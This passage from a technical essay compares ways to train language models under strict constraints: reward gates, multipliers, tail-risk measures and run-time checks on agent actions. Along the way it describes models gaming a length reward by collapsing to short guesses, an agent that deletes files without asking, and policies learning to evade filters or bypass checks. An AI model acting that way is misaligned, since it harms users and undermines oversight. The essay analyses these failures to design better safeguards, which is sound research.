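Changing only the cap on answer length can move a model from one situation to the other. Before training, Qwen3-30B got 5.0% of these hard maths problems right with a 512-token cap, which cut off 92% of its answers, and 54.4% with a 4,096-token cap.

The length limit determines how often one answer can earn both rewards. After training on correctness alone, only 14% of the 1.7B model's correct answers and 23% of the 4B model's were under 200 tokens. In the other study, at least 95% of GRPO's ungated answers fitted within 4,000 tokens on every benchmark, and average accuracy was the same as at the start, so most correct solutions must fit within that limit. When most correct solutions fit, small and large length weights give much the same results, because shortening the answers reduces accuracy only slightly.

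A high initial success rate does not by itself protect correctness. Llama-3.1-8B started at 55%, but separate normalisation still reduced it to bare guesses under a 128-token limit. Qwen3-30B, with a 512-token limit, is an intermediate case. Under the plain sum, its median answer fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then recovered but kept fluctuating. The run ended 13 points below correctness-only training.

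Three other differences probably matter less. The Nvidia team weighted every token equally in the loss, which removes the extra weight GRPO gives each token of a short guess. But the Dr.GRPO runs of Li and colleagues also removed it, and those models still collapsed. The Nvidia team also kept a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and colleagues tried such a penalty at two strengths with the plain sum. The weak one did not prevent the collapse, and the strong one stopped the models from learning anything. Finally, the Nvidia runs discarded some groups before each update. If the filter used the total reward, as its settings suggest, it would have kept groups of wrong answers with mixed lengths, where GRPO erases the weight.

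### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would keep the model, the problems and the token cap fixed and vary three things separately. The first is the success rate, varied by grouping the problems by how often the untrained model solves them, for example 5%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, with the cap high enough that few answers are cut off. The second is the overlap between the rewards, varied by setting the length limit so that either a tenth or nine tenths of the model's correct answers fit within it. The third is how the rewards are combined. GRPO on a weighted sum, Dr.GRPO on the same sum, and separate normalisation with weights applied afterwards would each run at auxiliary weights from 1 down to 0.01, alongside a gate and training on correctness alone.

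Each setting needs several seeds and at least two base models, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 behaved so differently. The runs must also be long, because with the sign check Qwen3-30B collapsed only late in training.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a weight works, because a weight of 0.01 might protect correctness only by being too small to affect length. A weight should count as successful only if answers are clearly shorter than after correctness-only training and accuracy is about the same. If one weight passes that test at every success rate once normalisation no longer cancels it, the scale argument is right and gates are convenient but unnecessary. If the largest safe weight shrinks with the success rate, as the three-action model predicts for Dr.GRPO, no fixed weight can suit a training set that includes problems the model almost never solves.

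## Can training make a model obey a strict constraint every time?

Even a weight that protected correctness on both hard and easy problems would let the policy fail occasionally, which is not good enough for a strict constraint. Developers can try to enforce such a constraint in three ways. They can withhold the task reward from any response that breaks the rule (a gate), raise a penalty until violations fall to a permitted rate (a multiplier), or leave the reward unchanged and block violations when the model runs. The two main comparisons of gates with multipliers contradict each other.

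In their driving study, Girgis and colleagues rewarded the model with the benchmark's score, which is zero if the car fails any safety check. Training with this all-or-nothing reward lowered the model's score on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612, while a model trained with multipliers and a 99% compliance target reached 0.774. The all-or-nothing reward also did worse with PPO, scoring 0.589 compared with 0.737 for multipliers.

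Li and colleagues found the reverse on maths. With the brevity reward, a multiplier method left Qwen3-1.7B's pass@4 at its starting value of 0.140, while their gate (TAG) raised it to 0.453. Using the smaller of the two rewards, which is high only when an answer is both correct and short, gave 0.142.

| | Driving | Maths, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate depended on | Every safety check | Correctness |
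| What the multiplier enforced | Each of three road rules kept 99% of the time | At least 50% of answers short |
| Score with the gate | 0.612 | 0.453 |
| Score with the multiplier | 0.774 | 0.140 |

### What each method protected

Most of the conflict comes from the second row. The driving study put multipliers on the rules that the policy was neglecting, whereas the maths study put its multiplier on brevity, the easy reward, and set no minimum for correctness. Li and colleagues trained on correctness plus $\nu$ times brevity, where $\nu$ rose while fewer than half the answers were short and fell otherwise. Once nearly all answers were short, $\nu$ dropped by 0.025 per update and reached zero within about twenty updates, after which the model trained on correctness alone.

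The model still did not recover. It finished at 13% accuracy with nine-token answers, while training on correctness alone took an untrained copy of the same model from 7% to 31%. By then the policy was probably sampling only short guesses, so even with the bonus for the shortcut removed, its groups contained no worked solutions to reinforce. The two Llama models solved about half their problems before training, and with the same multiplier their accuracy ended above 60%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone.

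Li and colleagues did not let their multipliers fall below zero. Moskovitz and colleagues' equality constraints, whose multipliers can go negative, might have helped here by penalising short answers once they passed the halfway mark.

Girgis and colleagues did put the threshold on correctness, and their models were more accurate than ones trained with separate normalisation alone, but their school arithmetic problems were much easier than the hard maths problems. On the hard problems, a 75% target would be out of reach, so the multiplier would keep rising. In their formula, a rising multiplier shrinks the weight on brevity towards zero, even in groups with no correct answer, where GRPO on a weighted sum gives brevity full strength. A multiplier might therefore protect correctness on hard problems, but Li and colleagues did not test that version.

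The minimum rule failed for lack of signal. Before training, 0.6% of the 1.7B model's answers were both correct and short. If all problems were equally hard, about 95% of groups of eight answers would contain no such answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. In the remaining groups, the short correct answer is often a lucky guess, and a long correct solution gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer.

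The driving gate gave the model plenty of reward to learn from, since the starting model already stayed on the road in 79% of scenes. A high score can't make up for a failed check in the same response, but higher scores on other responses can make up for failing more often. The expected reward is roughly the chance of passing every check times the average score for progress and comfort. A policy that passes 70% of the time with an average of 0.80 earns 0.56, while one that passes 66% of the time with an average of 0.90 earns 0.59, so training favors the policy that fails more often. The driving results partly fit this. Progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944, while the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 0.953 to 0.897.

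The overall score fell, although a trade of this kind should at least have raised it. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the multiplication, which sets the reward to zero after any violation. If all 16 sampled paths fail some check, a path that breaks one rule gets the same reward as a path that breaks three, so the policy cannot learn to break fewer.

### One per cent of a million

Neither result shows that training can make a model obey a strict constraint every time. Even the best driving model missed its 1% limit. A 1% limit also allows 10,000 violations in a million responses, and these can be concentrated on one kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent always deletes files without asking. If it commits no other violations, its average violation rate is 1%, but everyone who makes that request loses files.

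Average cost can be even more misleading when costs are graded, because a very safe response can offset an unsafe one. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average, −2.5, meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They call this *safety compensation*. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the usual average constraint did not make the model any safer.

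Their method, RePO, sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\bigr]$$

The two example costs become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the penalty stays on. Because these costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if practically all of them are zero, so limiting the average to zero limits the cost of each response. In each batch, the policy trains on helpfulness alone for responses with no excess cost, and on helpfulness minus the cost times a penalty weight $\lambda$ for the others. This weight never falls, but it has a cap.

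Peng and colleagues avoid an ordinary Lagrange multiplier because the theory behind it usually requires that some policy satisfy the constraint by a margin, which is impossible when the constraint is strict.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, which limits the average cost.

| | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
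| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF easily kept average cost within its limit of zero on both models, yet the cost model rated 9% of its responses on Alpaca and 23% on Llama unsafe. RePO was clearly safer and also scored higher on helpfulness, but it still did not satisfy its constraint. The cost model used in training rated 4% to 9% of its responses unsafe, and GPT-4, which had no part in training, rated about 30% unsafe.

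*Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes the opposite position. Its method also ignores negative values, but only after averaging, so costs of −10 and 5 average below zero and incur no penalty. The paper argues that enforcing the limit on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". That is a fair objection to a method that optimizes against the single worst response, but it applies less to RePO, which averages the excesses and so limits the influence of any one response. A large scoring error would still raise RePO's penalty weight, which never comes down.

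For a rule that a response either keeps or breaks, the cost is 0 or 1 and clipping changes nothing, because no response can be safe enough to offset another's violation. The violations can still all fall on one kind of prompt, as with the disk-space requests. A developer could set a separate limit for each kind, but would then have much less data for each one. With 50 kinds of prompt, a batch of 512 responses has about ten of each, so a 1% violation rate on one kind would show up in only about one batch in ten.

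### Limits on the worst cases

Another approach is to constrain the worst cases directly. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its worst ten episodes average 100.

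Five standard safe-learning algorithms were tested on simulated robots that had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. In the worst tenth of episodes, the constraint cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught them. The exception was CPO, which had an acceptable mean cost of 19 but a cost of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

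Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints on the navigation tasks, including some that train directly on the tail. As the constraints tightened, the robots stopped doing the task before the tail came within budget. Tail control worked on running tasks with a speed limit, and an ordinary multiplier with a lower internal budget was enough on the two tasks with the worst tails. They suggest that the outcome depends on how often the policy can produce an episode that is both safe and successful. If this carries over to language models, strict constraints should be easiest to train where nearly every prompt has a useful answer that complies.

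Language-model researchers have adopted the same measure. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses instead of all of them. A small fraction leaves few responses to learn from, since the worst 1% of a batch of 512 is about five responses.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. For every cost level $t$, the trained policy must exceed $t$ no more often than a reference policy does:

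$$\Pr[C_{\text{new}} > t] \le \Pr[C_{\text{ref}} > t]$$

If training requires that the new policy not produce a larger share of very harmful responses than a reference policy, a surplus of very safe responses cannot make up for extra very harmful ones. But if the reference policy breaks a rule in 2% of its responses, the new policy may too.

These tools add little for a pass-or-fail rule, where a violation costs 1 and any other response costs 0. If a policy breaks the rule with probability $p$, and $p$ is smaller than the tail fraction $\alpha$, the average cost in the tail is $p/\alpha$. With a 1% violation rate, the worst tenth of responses averages 0.1. Requiring that average to be at most 0.01 is the same as requiring a violation rate of at most 0.1%. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding a given cost, also reduces to a limit on the violation rate. The tail is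 more informative when measured over prompts instead of responses. In the disk-space example, the worst 1% of prompts has a violation rate of 100%. GRPO already samples a group of responses for each prompt, which provides data for this estimate, but in a small sample some prompts will look worst partly by chance.

### How large a penalty would be enough

A more radical objection is that no penalty inside a reward can secure a strict constraint. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents at run time, imagines a choice between a safe act worth 0 and a risky one. The risky act pays $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise breaks the rule and incurs a penalty $M$. Its expected reward is

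$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G - \varepsilon M$$

which is positive whenever $M < G(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. If the risky act pays 1 and breaks the rule once in 1,000 tries, the penalty must exceed 999. At one violation in a million tries, it must exceed 999,999. Whatever finite penalty the designer picks, some act will break the rule rarely enough to be worth the risk.

The argument rules out only a penalty fixed in advance to cover risks that nobody has measured, though that is the usual situation. For one act with a known risk, a finite penalty works, and 1,000 is enough in the first example.

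Besanson recommends recording violations as a separate cost with a limit of zero. Any policy that ever takes the risky act then breaks the constraint, however large the reward. Training still has to find a policy that obeys the constraint, though, and the multiplier it uses is a finite penalty at every step. Suppose every response takes the risky act and the violation rate is 0.001. With the step size of 20 from the earlier example, the multiplier grows by about 0.02 per update, so it needs about 50,000 updates to reach 999, the penalty that offsets the act's reward. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but training may end before the multiplier is large enough. If the penalty is capped, as in RePO, it stays too small to deter any act that needs a penalty above the cap.

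GRPO makes this worse because, at a violation rate of about 0.1%, 98.4% of groups of 16 samples contain no violation to learn from. Now suppose the policy takes the risky act half the time, so a typical group has eight risky and eight safe acts, and the penalty is 1,000, just over the threshold.

| | Advantage if no act breaks the rule | Advantage if one risky act breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky act, rule kept | 1.00 | 0.26 |
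| Risky act, rule broken | | −3.87 |
| Safe act | −1.00 | 0.26 |

The middle column applies to 99.2% of such groups. Averaged over all of them, the eight risky acts receive a total advantage of about +7.9, so the policy takes the risky act more often. A penalty of a billion gives the same figures to two decimal places, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. So under GRPO on a single combined score, no penalty of any size teaches the policy to choose the safe act.

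Dr.GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 1,000 would work on average, though the updates would be very large and very rare. Normalising the task and rule rewards separately and then weighting them also works if the rule's weight is large enough. In this group, the weight would have to be about 500, rising towards 1,000 as risky acts become rare.

The argument also assumes that violations occur at random. If the policy can learn to tell a disposable file from an important one, it can learn from the penalty. A designer can also change what counts as a violation. An agent that deletes files without asking may destroy something important only once in 1,000 deletions. Penalising every deletion made without asking turns this rare violation into a frequent one that can appear in nearly every group. The agent then also loses the 999 harmless deletions, which a designer with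 a truly strict constraint should be willing to give up.

### Putting the rule first

An order of priority might express a strict constraint even if a weight cannot. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that it is a category error to put safety or privacy in the same weighted sum as style or efficiency. Under a strict order of priority (a *lexicographic* order), responses are ranked by the rule first, and the task score only breaks ties.

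Within one group of responses, a penalty can rank every response that breaks the rule below every response that keeps it. If task scores run from 0 to 1, subtracting 2 from each response that breaks the rule is enough. But the penalty is finite, so it can still rank policies wrongly when scores are averaged over many samples. With this penalty, the risky act from Besanson's example averages 0.997, against 0 for the safe one.

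Ranking whole policies this way has the opposite problem, because any reduction in the violation rate, however small, outweighs any loss on the task. A policy that refuses every request ranks above a useful one that breaks the rule once in a million responses. The designer could ignore differences below some size, but that amounts to setting a target violation rate.

Zhou and colleagues stress that a system must know which constraints apply before it can rank them. The same question can be a harmless request for information, a privacy problem or a request for medical advice, depending on who is asking and why. If the system mistakes 1% of privacy cases for ordinary ones, the privacy rule fails in those cases however high it ranks. Zhou and colleagues propose a component that works out which objectives apply to each request, and they treat asking for clarification, refusing and requesting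 confirmation as actions the policy can choose. Their proposal is a framework, so it does not establish how accurate this component would be.

### Enforcement outside training

The remaining option is to leave the policy unchanged and block violations during generation. In *constrained decoding*, a program checks each possible next token. It gives zero probability to any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy and rescales the other probabilities. If the program is correct, the output always obeys the rule. This method suits rules about form, such as valid JSON, a fixed list of permitted answers or a particular alphabet.

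Constrained decoding does not suit rules about meaning, because no program can reliably tell from half a sentence whether the rest will reveal private information. It can also distort what the model writes. Suppose half the model's answers begin with A and half with B, and that 99% of the continuations after A break the rule while none of those after B do. If the developer sampled whole answers and threw away the violations, about 1% of the remaining answers would begin with A. Checking token by token doesn't change the first choice, because A still has a few legal continuations. Half the answers therefore still begin with A, then continue in a way to which the model assigns very low probability.

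For agents, the natural place to intervene is between the decision to act and the action. Besanson describes four points of control: a check before each action, a monitor while it runs, an audit afterwards and a route to a human reviewer. Strict constraints are best enforced by the check before each action if possible, because a later audit cannot reverse something like a deletion.

Where a check is placed matters as much as when it runs. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest check, since the model may ignore it. Code in the program that launches the agent's actions is stronger, but the agent may find a way to act without going through it. A tool that refuses forbidden requests is stronger still, and the strongest checks are outside the agent's process, in access permissions and network rules.

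Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. When the checks were exact, no action that broke a strict constraint went through. When the simulation made the checks unreliable, violations increased with the checks' error rate and depended much less on the number of opportunities to break a rule. These results are close to what one would expect from a simulation built around such checks, so they are weak evidence of how reliable real checks would be.

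The checks have their own limits:

- A check enforces the rule somebody wrote down. If that rule misses a class of harmful actions, the system will allow them and its records will show full compliance.
- Every action has to pass through the check. A shell command that deletes a file gets round a check placed only in the file-deletion tool.
- A simple check takes milliseconds. A check that asks another language model can double the time per step, and it can make random mistakes like the model it supervises.
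- A human reviewer has to answer while the action can still wait or be reversed. Besanson recommends blocking the action by default when no answer comes in time.

A filter's average miss rate can also mislead. If a policy attempts a violation in 1% of its responses and the filter misses 1% of attempts on average, about 100 violations per million responses would get through. This assumes the filter is equally likely to miss every kind of violation. If the policy attempts only one kind and the filter never detects that kind, all 10,000 attempts per million responses get through.

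Training is still useful alongside a filter, because a blocked action leaves the user's task unfinished, and a policy that attempts fewer forbidden actions gives the filter fewer to catch. But penalizing the policy when the filter blocks an action can teach it to evade the filter, as in Ward and colleagues' puzzles. Even without a penalty, blocking discourages forbidden actions somewhat, since an action that never runs gets no reward, but the policy can still find a route the filter doesn't cover.

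### What would settle it

A fair test would use one model, one task and one rule that a program can check without error. It would start from policies that break the rule in 50%, 5% and 0.5% of their responses, because the amount of signal in each group depends on that rate. It would train each policy with a gate on the rule, with multipliers at violation limits of 1% and zero, and with RePO's penalty, which never decreases. Each multiplier run would be done twice, once with the scores summed before normalising and once after. In a second version of the task, whether an act breaks the rule would depend on chance, as in Besanson's example, to test whether any method learns to avoid an act that usually goes well.

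A test of training methods would have to report each method's task score alongside its violation rate, because a policy that refuses everything never breaks the rule. It would also have to count violations separately for each kind of prompt, including kinds absent from training and prompts written to provoke violations. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level takes about 30,000 responses without a violation, so testing 50 kinds of prompt would take about 1.5 million.

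If a model trained using a multiplier with a limit of zero obeyed the constraint on every kind of prompt and kept its task score, the case for training would be strong, and the earlier failures would be due to thresholds set on the wrong reward or at the wrong level. If violations remained concentrated on a few kinds of prompt under every method, better ways of combining the rewards would not solve the problem. Even a test that found no violations could only put an upper bound on the violation rate, not prove that it is zero. A designer who needs the rule to hold every time therefore also needs a program that checks every response or action, and a rule precise enough for the program to check.
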